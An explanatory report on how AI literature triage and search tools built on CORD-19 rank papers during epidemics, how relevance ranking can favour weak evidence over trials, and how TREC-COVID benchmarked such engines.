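# AI literature triage in public health emergencies and the risk of misleading clinicians and researchers

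## What literature triage tools do and why emergencies create demand for them

Literature triage is the use of software to decide which papers a person reads first, or at all. Doctors and researchers use it when a subject has more papers than they can read, which happens within weeks in an epidemic. The software saves them a great deal of time, but it can also leave a competent reader with a wrong view of what the evidence shows, even if every paper it lists is real and on topic. This failure, misleading retrieval, is hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

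In late July 2020, a hospital doctor might have had an hour to find out whether dexamethasone, a common steroid, helps patients with COVID-19. The open collection behind most COVID-19 search tools then held 191,175 articles. The organisers of TREC-COVID, a public evaluation of search engines, had people with biomedical training check 680 of them against the dexamethasone question. Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021) report in *Searching for scientific evidence in a pandemic* that 91 answered it in full and another 109 in part. The organisers assumed that an assessor could check 50 articles an hour for relevance alone. At that pace, the doctor could check a quarter of the 200 useful articles in an hour, but only if something had already picked them out from the rest of the collection.

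### CORD-19

The collection was the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19). The White House requested it (Voorhees, Alam and colleagues, 2020, *TREC-COVID*), and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released the first version on 16 March 2020. The institute's partners included the US National Library of Medicine, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Microsoft Research, IBM Research and the data-science platform Kaggle. A centre at Georgetown University coordinated the work.

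*CORD-19* (Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of papers drawn from PubMed and PubMed Central (the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical papers and its archive of full texts), the World Health Organization's COVID-19 database, and the servers bioRxiv, medRxiv and arXiv, which host preprints (papers made public before peer review). A paper qualified if its title, abstract or body text contained "COVID", "COVID-19", "Coronavirus", "Corona virus", "2019-nCoV", "SARS-CoV", "MERS-CoV" or the full name of either of two older diseases, SARS and MERS. The rule did not test study design or quality, so a paper's presence in CORD-19 is no sign that its findings are sound.

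The table gives the collection's size at successive releases. The figures up to July 2020 come from Roberts and colleagues, the September figure from Wang and Lo (2020), *Text mining approaches for dealing with the rapidly expanding literature on COVID-19*, and the last from Abd-alrazaq, Nashwan and colleagues (2024), *Machine Learning–Based Approach for Identifying Research Gaps*.

| Release | Entries |
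|---|---|
| 16 March 2020 | about 28,000 |
| 10 April 2020 | 51,103 |
| 1 May 2020 | 59,851 |
| 19 May 2020 | 128,492 |
| 19 June 2020 | 157,817 |
| 16 July 2020 | 191,175 |
| 15 September 2020 | more than 260,000 |
| 2 June 2022 (final) | 1,121,433 |

Roberts and colleagues put the total at more than 280,000 entries in their July 2021 overview. A study can have more than one entry. The curators merged obvious duplicates but kept a preprint and its later journal version separate because the text can change a good deal between the two. They also added PubMed, which the early versions had left out, at about the time of the two May releases, so the doubling of entries in the eighteen days between those releases does not mean that the literature itself doubled.

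Much of the collection was also old. In mid-June 2020 it held some 47,000 papers and 7,000 preprints from that year, nearly 40% of the total, and the rest was earlier coronavirus research. The final release was even less selective. Abd-alrazaq and colleagues excluded 300,540 entries that had no abstract, 225,964 from before 2020 and a few thousand that were not in English, which left about 588,000. A third of those had abstracts containing none of the seven COVID-19 terms they searched for. Many of these papers were probably included because of a passing mention in the body text.

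A search engine built on CORD-19 therefore had to find the COVID-19 papers inside a much larger mass of coronavirus papers. It also could not find material missing from the collection, which Lo and colleagues list as technical reports, government documents, most social science, and many of the Chinese-language papers from the first weeks of the epidemic, when Chinese doctors had seen nearly all the patients. The Allen Institute for AI (2020) cautions in the notes accompanying the data that it had cleaned the records well enough for text-mining research, but not for people who wanted to read papers about the disease. Within months, dozens of tools were offering the collection to those readers.

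### Four kinds of tool

Lo and colleagues name four difficulties that clinicians faced in 2020: keeping up with new papers, finding what was useful in the older coronavirus literature, extracting information from papers, and putting the findings together. Different tools address different difficulties, but sorting them by what they don't show users is more useful for understanding how they might mislead.

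Of the triage tools, search engines leave out the least. They select the documents in a collection that match a question (retrieval), then order them by how well they are estimated to match (relevance ranking). The engine that Teodoro, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Information Retrieval in an Infodemic* lists papers from most to least likely to answer the query. Every retrieved paper stays on the list, but few people read to the end, so a paper in position 400 will probably go unread. COVTriage, a Swiss tool for clinicians and researchers, lets the user influence the order by typing keywords and picking a focus, such as chemicals or diseases. As Caucheteur, Pendlington and colleagues (2022) explain in *COVoc and COVTriage*, the tool then scores each paper on its original search score, the number of distinct concepts from the chosen focus, and how densely those concepts occur.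 A long, unfocused review article could score well on all three.

Some classifiers screen papers for systematic reviews, which bring together the results of all the eligible studies on a question and normally take months or years. A review that is updated as new studies appear is called a living systematic review. Much of the labour goes into screening, in which people read thousands of titles and abstracts and reject most of them. Cochrane, which produces such reviews, gave part of this job to software in January 2021. *Machine learning reduced workload for the Cochrane COVID-19 Study Register* (Shemilt, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2022) describes the software's logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier trained on 59,513 records that people had already sorted. The model gives each new record a score from 0 to 100, and the workflow discards any record that scores below 7.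 In a test on 4,722 records from January 2021, it discarded 25 of the 2,310 eligible ones. Readers can scroll down to low-ranked papers in a ranked list, but nobody looks at the records this workflow discards, and people who later use the register can't tell that those records were ever found.

Curated feeds use people to screen papers. The best known for COVID-19 is LitCovid, from the US National Library of Medicine. *COVID-19 Publications in Family Medicine Journals in 2020* describes how its curators search PubMed by keyword, filter the results manually and sort the remaining papers into eight categories, such as treatment, transmission and case report. In the autumn of 2020 it held about 52,000 papers, a fifth of the CORD-19 total, and by November 2024 more than 437,000, according to *Patient-Related Metadata Reported in Sequencing Studies of SARS-CoV-2*. Readers of a feed don't see which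 papers were rejected or why, and the reasons depend on what the curators wanted. The curators of Reactome, a database of biological pathways, screened several COVID-19 collections in 2020 and rejected about 95% of the articles. Many of these may have been excellent clinical studies, but they were rejected because they lacked the molecular data that the database needed, as *Advancing curation of viral life cycles, host interactions, and therapeutics in Reactome* explains.

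Answer tools go further than other triage tools by having a language model write a cited answer from the papers they retrieve. A similar early system, CAiRE-COVID (2020), took a question, found passages in several papers that seemed to answer it, and summarized them briefly. Doctors now use much more capable commercial products of this type at work. Readers of the answer can't see the papers the tool failed to retrieve, and they have to open the citations to see the ones it did retrieve. If they don't open them, they will learn that two trials disagree, or that one had 40 patients and the other 6,000, only if the answer mentions it.

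Wang and Lo catalogued 39 systems for the COVID-19 literature by late 2020, and most used CORD-19 in some way. A gap or an error in that collection could therefore turn up in many tools, and a doctor who checked one search engine against another was not necessarily consulting independent sources.

### What is different about an emergency

Medical literature was too large to read long before 2020, but search engines made it tolerably easy to find relevant papers. Roberts and colleagues identify three features of a pandemic that make this harder. They had COVID-19 in mind, but nothing in their account applies only to coronaviruses, and it can also be compared with the Bundibugyo Ebola epidemic of 2026.

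Research questions change during an emergency. In April 2020 the evaluation's topics included the origin of the virus and the early symptoms of the disease. By July the organisers had added dexamethasone and mRNA vaccines. Search terms changed too. Voorhees and colleagues describe early queries for "Wuhan virus", then "2019-nCoV" and plain "coronavirus", before people settled on the official names, SARS-CoV-2 for the virus and COVID-19 for the disease. A search for the official names alone can miss the earliest reports, while a search for "coronavirus" also returns work on SARS and MERS. Software that learns from past decisions can likewise miss new topics. Three of the 25 eligible records that Cochrane's classifier discarded were about mutations of the virus, and Shemilt and colleagues suspect that the training records, from the first months of the pandemic, contained few such studies.

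Later studies may also refine an early result, contradict it or, as Teodoro and colleagues note, prove it wrong, but the early paper usually stays in the index unchanged. Authors revise preprints, and journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers they have published. CORD-19 was unstable too, losing about 7,000 articles between its releases of 1 May and 19 May 2020, although about 2,000 of them had only received a new identifier. Roberts and colleagues conclude that the best way to search probably differs from one stage of a pandemic to the next. At the start, there are few papers, and searchers want any information they can find. Later, the collection is full of outdated early claims, and a good search may need to filter out many of them.

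People searching the medical literature can ordinarily limit themselves to peer-reviewed journals and miss little. In a pandemic, however, the most up-to-date information may exist only as a preprint. *A scientometric overview of CORD-19* found that preprint servers were among the largest single sources in the collection. Voorhees and colleagues describe a tension between releasing findings quickly and vetting them first, and every triage tool has to strike some balance between the two. The major trial of dexamethasone did not appear in a journal until July 2020, so no search limited to journals could have found it in June. A tool that includes preprints avoids that delay, but it also includes a great deal that no reviewer has checked.

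### Two kinds of reader

Clinicians and researchers want different things from the same collection of papers. A clinician needs a sound answer quickly, and a few of the right papers are enough. A researcher writing a systematic review needs every eligible study, because missing one can change the conclusion, and will read many irrelevant papers to find them all.

Two standard measures correspond roughly to these needs. Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant papers that the tool returns. Suppose a collection contains 20 papers relevant to a question, and a tool returns 10 papers, of which 8 are relevant. Its precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The clinician wastes time on only 2 papers, but the researcher misses 12 relevant studies and does not know which ones.

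A classifier can usually gain recall by giving up precision, or the reverse. Cochrane requires a recall of at least 99% from any classifier it uses, and Shemilt and colleagues set the cut-off score low enough to reach that. In the January 2021 test, recall was 98.9% and precision 64%, so screeners still had 3,584 records to read, more than a third of them ineligible. This cut their reading by about a quarter, which is worthwhile for a team that maintains a register but would be useless to a doctor with only an hour to read.

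High precision does not guarantee a sound answer either. Tests of search engines generally count a paper as relevant if it is about the question asked (topical relevance), whatever the quality of its evidence. The doctor also needs papers with evidential value, meaning how much a paper should change a reader's belief about the answer, given its design, conduct and current status. If the 8 relevant papers the tool found in the example are small studies without a control group, and the one large randomised trial is among the 12 it missed, precision is still 80%, but the doctor may well choose the wrong treatment.

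Roberts and colleagues left open which measure better reflects what people need from a search in a pandemic. Answering that would have required a study of users, and the most relevant users were busy with COVID-19. Developers had mostly built tools for general search and exploration, and Wang and Lo remark that very few of the systems in production had a clinical focus. Cochrane's staff found a similar mismatch when they began using the classifier's scores to decide what to read first. The top-ranked records were almost always eligible, but often they were not interventional studies, which test a treatment by giving it to patients and which the team considered the higher priority. Shemilt and colleagues attributed this to the training data, in which observational studies were far more common.

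## How relevance ranking works and how it can favour weak evidence

As with Cochrane's classifier, the order of a search engine's results depends on how its developers built it, and most search engines rank papers by how well their text matches the question. CO-Search, which the software company Salesforce built on CORD-19 in 2020, is a useful example because its developers published the formulas. *CO-Search* (Esteva, Kale and colleagues, 2020) describes the design, and *COVID-19 information retrieval with deep-learning based semantic search* (Esteva, Kale and colleagues, 2021) adds the settings and a test of each component.

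### CO-Search step by step

CO-Search retrieves the 1,000 papers that best match a question and then reorders them. The retrieval stage combines two keyword scores with a score for similarity of meaning.

One of the keyword scores, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), counts how often a word from the question occurs in a paper and gives more weight to words that few papers contain:

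TF-IDF(t, d) = tf(t, d) × [log((1 + n) / (1 + df(t))) + 1]

Here tf(t, d) is the number of times the word t occurs in paper d, n is the number of papers in the collection, and df(t) is the number that contain the word. If 500 papers in a collection of 128,000 contain "dexamethasone" and 60,000 contain "patients", one occurrence of "dexamethasone" counts for 6.5 and one of "patients" for 1.8. The developers left out any word that occurs in fewer than three papers, so the name of a new drug that appears in only one or two would not affect this score.

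The other keyword score, BM25, also favours rare words but limits the credit for repetition. It multiplies each word's rarity weight by

tf × (k₁ + 1) / [tf + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L)]

where L is the paper's length divided by the average length. With the settings in CO-Search (k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75), ten mentions of a word in a paper of average length count only about twice as much as one.

Keyword scores miss papers that describe the same thing in different words. CO-Search therefore uses a language model, Siamese-BERT, to turn each paragraph and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The developers paired paragraphs with the titles of papers cited in them, added an equal number of false pairs, and trained the model to tell the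 two kinds apart. This gave them more than a million examples without any labelling by hand. However, a citation counted as a match whether the paragraph relied on the paper or criticised it.

The next step mixes the embedding score with TF-IDF, for a question q and a paper d with paragraphs p:

C(q, d) = 0.7 × max cos(p, q) + 0.3 × TF-IDF(q, d)

The formula takes the maximum over all the paper's paragraphs, so one closely matching paragraph is enough for a high embedding score, even if it is a speculative remark in the discussion section. CO-Search then ranks the papers by C, ranks them separately by BM25, and merges the two lists by reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), which uses only a paper's position on each list:

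RRF(q, d) = 1 / (k + rank by C) + 1 / (k + rank by BM25), with k = 60

A paper at the top of both lists scores 2/61, or 0.0328, and a paper in tenth place on both scores 2/70, or 0.0286. This difference is small, so the re-ordering stage can easily reverse their order.

In that stage, a question-answering model extracts several short candidate answers from the retrieved paragraphs. Its developers had trained it on questions about Wikipedia articles and then on questions from PubMed. Each candidate answer that also occurs in a paper raises the paper's score by a tenth:

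Q(q, d) = 1.1^N, where N is the number of candidate answers found in the paper

Another model writes a summary of the retrieved text, in fewer than 65 words. A paper gains if one of its paragraphs resembles this summary:

S(q, d) = ½ + ½ × max cos(p, summary)

S is 1 for a perfect match and ½ for a paper with no resemblance to the summary. The final score is the product of the three parts:

R(q, d) = S × Q × RRF

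These formulas have no term for study design, sample size, peer review, retraction or date. When Esteva and colleagues switched parts of the system off, they found that Q and S together improved the benchmark results by only 1–2%. Text matching accounted for most of the ranking quality that the benchmark measured.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor asks whether a certain drug reduces deaths in severe COVID-19. The collection contains an uncontrolled case series of 30 patients, written in almost the same words as the doctor's question. It also contains a randomised trial of 3,000 patients. The trial's title names the drug's class, and its text uses "28-day mortality" instead of "deaths". The values below are invented.

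| | Case series | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by C | 1 | 8 |
| Rank by BM25 | 1 | 20 |
| RRF | 0.0328 | 0.0272 |
| Candidate answers found (N) | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 1.331 | 1.100 |
| S | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Final score R | 0.041 | 0.025 |

The case series scores about 63% higher than the trial. The trial would need to contain seven of the candidate answers, instead of one, to overtake it from the same positions. The scores would have been the same if the trial had enrolled 30,000 patients instead of 3,000, or if the case series had been retracted.

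The formula is not biased against trials. If the doctor's words had appeared in the trial report and not in the case series, the trial would have ranked first. The example shows only that a paper's evidential value has no direct effect on its rank. Tests would be needed to find out how often weak studies actually rank first.

### Covidex and COVIDScholar

Covidex, another 2020 search engine, from the University of Waterloo and New York University, ranks paragraphs by BM25 and passes the best results to a language model called monoT5, which estimates the probability that a passage is relevant to the question. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (*Covidex*, 2020) had no COVID-19 training data at first, so they trained the model on about 500,000 pairs of web queries and relevant passages from Microsoft's Bing search engine. A high score therefore means that a passage looks like a good answer to a web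 search. To keep the service fast, they re-ranked only the top 96 results, so a trial in 97th place on the keyword list could not move up however well it answered the question.

COVIDScholar, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, adds a classifier's "COVID-19 relevance" score to BM25. Papers on similar viruses also score highly, which Dagdelen, Trewartha and colleagues (2023), in *COVIDScholar*, regard as an advantage. Their example is TMPRSS2, an enzyme that helps both SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus enter cells. Useful work on blocking it in SARS already existed in early 2020, and COVIDScholar ranked those papers higher, whereas a comparable Google Scholar search returned mostly cancer research.

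Covidex ranks passages higher if they look like answers, and COVIDScholar ranks papers higher if they match the query and concern the right family of diseases. Neither score includes study quality, but both teams addressed part of the problem outside the ranking. Covidex lets users filter by date, journal and source, so a careful reader can separate preprints from journal articles. COVIDScholar merges a preprint with its published version and prioritises the published text. It matches the two by a shared identifier or title, so a paper whose title changed on publication could still appear twice.

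### How a ranking can mislead

The ranking in the worked example uses topical relevance as a proxy for evidential value. Weak studies can also fill the first page of results when the ranking doesn't favour them, because they are quicker to carry out and so more numerous early in an epidemic. Suppose 100 papers match a question equally well and 5 of them are randomised trials. If the 100 papers appear in effectively random order, there is a 58% chance that none of the trials will be in the first ten results.

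Keyword scores and embeddings also tend to place papers on a related virus near the top, because those papers share much of their vocabulary with papers on the new one. This helps a virologist looking for drug targets, as the TMPRSS2 example shows. But it can mislead a doctor who mistakes a treatment result in one disease for a result in the other, for example by reading a trial in Zaire Ebola as evidence about the Bundibugyo species.

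Early papers keep nearly the same rank after later work has overturned them, because their text still matches the question equally well. If a large trial refutes a case series and ranks just above it in both of CO-Search's lists, the case series drops only one place in each. The trial may not rank above it at all, because a paper reporting that a treatment failed can use different words from the paper that first proposed it.

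A ranking may also make one piece of evidence look like several. If six reviews and commentaries repeat the result of the same small study, CO-Search scores each of them separately, and all six may appear on the first page. A reader who does not trace the references will see apparent agreement among six sources. The multiplier S can make this worse because it raises the scores of papers that resemble the rest of the retrieved text.

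Gaps in the collection are hard to see because a search always ranks some paper first. Reciprocal rank fusion discards the original scores and keeps only the positions, so a paper at the top of both lists scores 2/61 whether it answers the question perfectly or is only the closest match available. A doctor who searches for a trial that the collection lacks will still get a full page of results, with no sign that the most important paper is missing.

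Finally, generated text can feed back into the ranking. CO-Search's summariser reads the first four sentences of each retrieved paragraph and stops at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it covers only a handful of paragraphs. The system then compares all the retrieved papers with that summary. If those few paragraphs come from case series reporting "improved oxygenation", the summary will probably mention it, and the same phrase may be among the candidate answers. Papers that contain the phrase then move up the ranking, while a trial that found no difference in deaths gets no such boost. The effect was small on average in the developers' test, but the test measured relevance, and all of these papers would have counted as relevant.

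### What has changed in current answer tools

Answer tools begin with much the same steps. Ai2 Scholar QA, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few with a fully published design (Singh, Chang and colleagues, *Ai2 Scholar QA*, 2025). A language model rewrites the user's question for two search services, which return up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts. The full-text passage search ranks results by embedding similarity and BM25, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. A re-ranking model then reads each text alongside the question and keeps the 50 highest-scoring. A large language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the paper appeared, copies out useful quotations, groups them by theme and writes a section on each theme.

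Re-ranking by a language model should place fewer off-topic papers near the top, but the developers still tuned the system for relevance. They had GPT-4 Turbo label passages as relevant or not, and in a sample its labels matched human annotators' labels 80% of the time. To choose the re-ranker, they had GPT-4o grade passages for relevance from 0 to 3. Neither the ranking formula nor these labels account for study design. The model that selects the quotations could in principle take it into account, but it is instructed to choose text that directly helps to answer the question.

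If no quotation fits a planned section, the tool's model writes the section from what it learned in training and labels it "LLM Memory". Singh and colleagues added this feature because many questions needed background that the retrieved papers did not provide. In a new epidemic, however, the model's training data may predate the first case.

OpenScholar, an earlier system by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions, adds citation counts to its relevance scores. It also uses them to choose the top papers from one of its three search sources (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024, *OpenScholar*). Citations are a rough sign of importance in a settled field, but in an emergency they favour whatever came out first, because even a decisive trial has none on the day it appears. Flawed papers also collect citations. *Officially corrected errors persist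 in AI training data* (2026) reports that, according to a public citation index, 53% of a random sample of 400 retracted papers had been cited in work published a year or more after the retraction.

Many newer tools search more than once. OpenScholar generates a draft and feedback on it, then searches again if the feedback identifies missing content. *Lit3R* (2026) describes a system in which a verifier identifies missing evidence and the system breaks the question down again, for up to three rounds. Repeated searching could correct the error in the worked example, since a second search for "28-day mortality" would probably find the trial. It also introduces a new form of feedback, because the first results shape the later searches. If the verifier classifies three agreeing case series as sufficient, the system will stop before it finds the trial.

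Extra stages also make it harder to tell why a paper appears in an answer. For *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked Asta, the successor to Ai2 Scholar QA, the same ten questions twice, four days apart, in late 2025. The questions were about research evaluation, not medicine. The cited papers changed noticeably between the two rounds and did not match the papers the tool had listed as relevant. For one question, it listed 30 relevant papers and cited 40. This may be partly because the tool can also cite papers mentioned in the passages it retrieves.

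There is some evidence that current systems favour stronger studies. In July 2026, *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search, on questions based on 20 new Cochrane reviews. On average, a response found 39% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. Each doubling of a study's sample size raised the odds of a chatbot finding it by 50%, so a trial of 800 patients would have about 3.4 times the odds of a trial of 100.

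This is evidence against the claim that AI search generally prefers weak evidence, but it does not show what happens in emergencies. All the studies in that comparison had already met Cochrane's criteria, so it compared large eligible studies with small ones, not trials with case series. Of the 143 studies that the chatbots cited but Cochrane had excluded, 37 had an ineligible design. Liu and colleagues could not tell why the chatbots favoured large studies. The chatbots may treat sample size as a sign of reliability, or they may find well-known trials more easily. If they favour large trials because those are well known, this would help least in the first weeks of an epidemic, when the best trial may also be the newest.

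### Adding quality to the score

The ranking can also directly account for the strength of evidence. In the worked example, a multiplier of 1.7 for randomised trials would have put the trial first. *Med-R²* (2025), which covers papers, guidelines and books, describes a re-ranker of this general kind that sorts documents by their place in a hierarchy of evidence. In *Med-R³* (2025), a language model assigns each document to one of six levels, from systematic reviews at the top to background information and expert opinion at the bottom.

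A hierarchy of study types would help with the case series, but it does not account for the quality of individual studies. A fraudulent randomised trial ranks above an honest cohort study, and a systematic review of poor early studies ranks above both. *META-RAG* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines several criteria. It gives each article 1 to 7 points for its publication type and a bonus for being recent. A language model then judges the article's methods and how closely its patients, treatment and outcomes match the case in question.

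The system was tested on multiple-choice medical questions with four small language models. Filtering the evidence helped Llama 3 8B the most, raising its score from 32.6% to 44.0%. With no evidence it scored 38.7%, so unfiltered papers that merely matched the question had made its answers worse. Much larger models may be harder to mislead in this way, and exam questions have agreed answers, which questions in a new epidemic often lack.

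The way META-RAG removes inconsistent evidence could cause trouble in an emergency. The system measures how much each article adds to the disagreement among the retrieved articles. It keeps articles that add little, but those that add a lot must pass a reliability threshold. Suppose nine case series support a drug and one trial finds no benefit. Removing the trial would end the disagreement, so only the trial has to pass the threshold. A good trial should pass, but if the language model wrongly rates it as unreliable, the system will discard the best study and keep the nine weak ones.

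*VERIRAG* (Mohole, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls ordinary retrieval "methodologically blind" and uses a language model to check each paper on 11 points, such as missing data, sample size and control of confounding. The paper's quality score q is the average result on the checks that apply. The system then multiplies q by a factor that shrinks as the paper's text overlaps more with papers already considered. Suppose five papers repeat one weak finding, each with q = 0.5, and a trial with q = 0.9 contradicts it. Without the overlap factor, the five papers outweigh the trial by 2.5 to 0.9. If the system rates four of them as 80% redundant, their total falls to 0.9, equal to the trial's score. But the system measures overlap by comparing wording, so papers that paraphrase the same source would still count almost in full.

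VERIRAG did better than the alternatives its developers tried on four sets of medical claims, one of which involved retracted papers. Its checks rely on what authors report, so a carefully written fabrication could pass them. A language model's own knowledge is not a safe substitute for checking whether a paper has been retracted. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models, GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek R1 72B, the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles without online search. The models classified between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted.

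A tool can instead show readers what kind of study each paper is and let them decide how much weight to give it. EpiLens, a software package for outbreak research, labels papers by type, data and location, and links each label to the passages that support it. In *EpiLens*, Perri, Cattuto and Paolotti (2026) used it on 2,297 papers and found that 53% of those linked to estimates of how fast a disease spreads were based on models, compared with 15% of those linked to estimates of how often it kills. A plain ranked list would not show this difference. Labels can be wrong too, but readers can check them against the linked passages more easily than they can check a number hidden inside a score.

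### The developers' judgement of the risk

In June 2020, Esteva and colleagues, who developed CO-Search, warned that only some of the many papers being published were scientific, rigorous and peer-reviewed, and that false findings could spread quickly. They added that doctors and policymakers were short of time and might be less sceptical than usual of the search results, and that decisions based on false results "might jeopardize trust or public health and safety". They still believed that the benefits outweighed the risks, and they repeated both the warning and this judgement in the journal version of April 2021.

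The journal version also describes CO-Search as "designed to limit misinformation in a time of crisis". It does this by searching only a collection of scientific papers, which keeps out most of what circulates on the open web. The ranking does not separate sound findings from false ones within that collection.

There is a good case for the developers' judgement. Wang and Lo estimated that several hundred new COVID-19 papers appeared each day in 2020, so nobody could read everything, and the realistic alternative was for doctors to search unaided. Ordinary keyword search also ignores study quality, and it misses papers that use different words. In the developers' test, keyword search alone (BM25) filled 24% of the first five places with relevant papers, compared with 88% for the full system, although other teams' keyword searches did much better than 24%. If weak studies appear either way,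 a tool that finds more of the relevant papers gives a doctor a better chance of seeing the good ones.

This argument is based on comparing CO-Search with having no such tool, so it does not show that CO-Search was better than the same tool with a preprint label or study-type filter, which would have taken little work to add. Covidex offered filters by journal and source using information already in CORD-19. The argument also depends on doctors treating a polished list with as much caution as the results of their own rough search, and the developers' warning about time pressure gives some reason to doubt that they do.

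To support the judgement, the developers would have needed to give clinicians real questions and a time limit, with some using CO-Search and others their usual search tools. They would then have had to compare the clinicians' conclusions with the best evidence available at the time, and count the cases in which a weak or false study led to a wrong decision. Salesforce reported no such study, and its competitors were in a similar position. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Rapidly Deploying a Neural Search Engine for the COVID-19 Open Research Dataset*, asked whether their own system was any good and answered, "Quite honestly, we don't know." They also pointed out that tests of ranking alone often lead to different conclusions from tests with people, so even an excellent benchmark score would not have shown whether the system was good.

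## Benchmark tests of COVID-19 search engines

A public test of COVID-19 search engines was just starting in April 2020, when the developers of Covidex admitted that they did not know whether their engine was any good. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had long evaluated search software through its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). For the pandemic, it joined the National Library of Medicine, the Allen Institute for AI and two universities to organise TREC-COVID. The results are the most detailed evidence on how well the engines of 2020 ranked papers by relevance, but the test's design limits what a doctor can conclude from a good score.

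### The design of TREC-COVID

TREC-COVID had five rounds. The organisers released the topics for the first round on 15 April 2020 and for the last on 22 July, with 19 to 31 days between releases. Each round used a recent version of CORD-19. The first round had 30 topics, and each later round added five, for a total of 50.

Each topic consisted of a keyword query, a question and a longer narrative. For one topic, the query was "coronavirus remdesivir", the question was whether remdesivir is an effective treatment for COVID-19, and the narrative specified clinical outcomes in patients who had received the drug. The organisers took ideas for topics from searches at the National Library of Medicine and Twitter discussions, and tried to balance laboratory science, clinical medicine and public health. Only four of the 50 topics concerned a particular treatment for patients: hydroxychloroquine,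 remdesivir, vitamin D and dexamethasone. An engine could therefore do badly on treatment questions and still have a high average score.

For each topic, a team submitted a list of up to 1,000 papers, ordered from most to least likely to be relevant. A set of these lists is called a run. Roberts and colleagues count 556 runs from 92 teams, though some teams may have entered under more than one name. In an automatic run, software processed the topics without human intervention. In a manual run, a person helped, for example by rewording a query. A feedback run was also automatic, but the software could learn from relevance labels that assessors had assigned in earlier rounds.

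The assessors were 17 professional indexers from the National Library of Medicine, ten medical students whose clinical placements had stopped, and 40 other people with medical or biomedical training. They made 69,318 judgments, using three labels:

- **Relevant:** the paper answers the topic's question on its own, though it need not contain everything known about the topic.
- **Partially relevant:** the paper answers part of the question, and a reader would need other information to complete the answer.
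- **Not relevant:** everything else.

As is standard in such evaluations, only one person judged each paper for a topic, so the organisers could not measure how often two assessors would have disagreed.

### Why most papers have no label

Labelling all 191,175 papers in the July collection for all 50 topics would have required more than 9.5 million judgments. At the organisers' assumed rate of 50 an hour, this would have taken one person nearly a century of full-time work. The organisers instead used pooling, in which assessors judge only the papers that the competing systems rank near the top.

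In Round 1, the organisers took one run from each of the 56 teams and pooled its first seven papers on every topic. The pool would have contained 11,760 entries if no two teams had found the same paper, but Voorhees and colleagues report about 7,000. Including some papers that assessors had labelled beforehand, Round 1 ended with 8,691 labels, covering 0.57% of the 1.53 million possible pairs of topic and paper. The final collection has labels for about 0.7% of its pairs, a high share for a test of this kind.

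The usual measures count an unlabelled paper as irrelevant, but the Round 1 pools missed many relevant papers. After Round 1, assessors labelled the papers ranked 8 to 14 in the same runs. *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1* (Voorhees, 2020) gives the counts for each topic. In total, 1,070 of the 5,770 extra papers (19%) were at least partially relevant, compared with 27% in the original set. The official Round 1 scores had counted all 1,070 as irrelevant.

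The extra labels barely changed the order of the systems. Voorhees compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and found values above 0.95 for all four measures. A month later she added labels from Round 2. The overall order was again stable, but one run rose 33 places on one measure (Voorhees, 2020, *Effect on System Rankings of Further Extending Pools for TREC-COVID Round 1*). The labels were good enough to compare most systems, but rankings based on them could still badly misplace a particular one.

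Voorhees also describes a rule of thumb from earlier evaluations that if more than a third of the labelled papers on a topic are relevant, many more relevant papers probably remain unlabelled. In the final TREC-COVID collection, 33 of the 50 topics exceed that limit. For the topic on cytokine storm, a dangerous overreaction of the immune system, the share is 77%. Voorhees and Roberts nevertheless found no apparent problems when they applied the existing quality tests to the complete collection (*On the Quality of the TREC_COVID IR Test Collections*, 2021), though they note that no known test can prove that such a collection is sound.

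NIST published the relevance labels after each round, so a system submitting a feedback run could have put papers already labelled as relevant at the top of its next list. To keep the competition fair, the organisers used residual scoring: before scoring a run, they removed every paper that an assessor had already judged for the topic. Scores after Round 1 therefore measure how well a system found additional papers once the most obvious ones had been removed, whereas a doctor using a search engine sees the full list.

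### Three measures and a short calculation

P@5, one of three measures the organisers emphasised in Round 1, is precision in the first five results, counting partially relevant papers as relevant. If three of the first five papers are at least partially relevant, P@5 is 0.6.

nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) covers the first ten places and gives more credit for better papers and higher positions. A relevant paper has a gain of 2, a partially relevant one a gain of 1, and any other paper a gain of 0. The measure multiplies each gain by a discount that depends on the paper's place i, and adds up the results:

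DCG@10 = sum over places 1 to 10 of gain(i) × 1 / log₂(i + 1)

It then divides this sum by the highest sum possible for any ordering of the labelled papers. A score of 1 means that no other list could have scored higher.

Suppose a topic has three known relevant papers, two fully relevant and one partially relevant. A search engine ranks them first, third and fourth, and no other paper in its top ten is relevant.

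| Place | Label | Gain | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relevant | 2 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 2 | Not relevant | 0 | 0.631 | 0 |
| 3 | Partially relevant | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 4 | Relevant | 2 | 0.431 | 0.861 |

The total is 3.361. The ideal order puts the two fully relevant papers first and the partially relevant one third, for a total of 3.762. The engine's nDCG@10 is 3.361 / 3.762, or 0.89.

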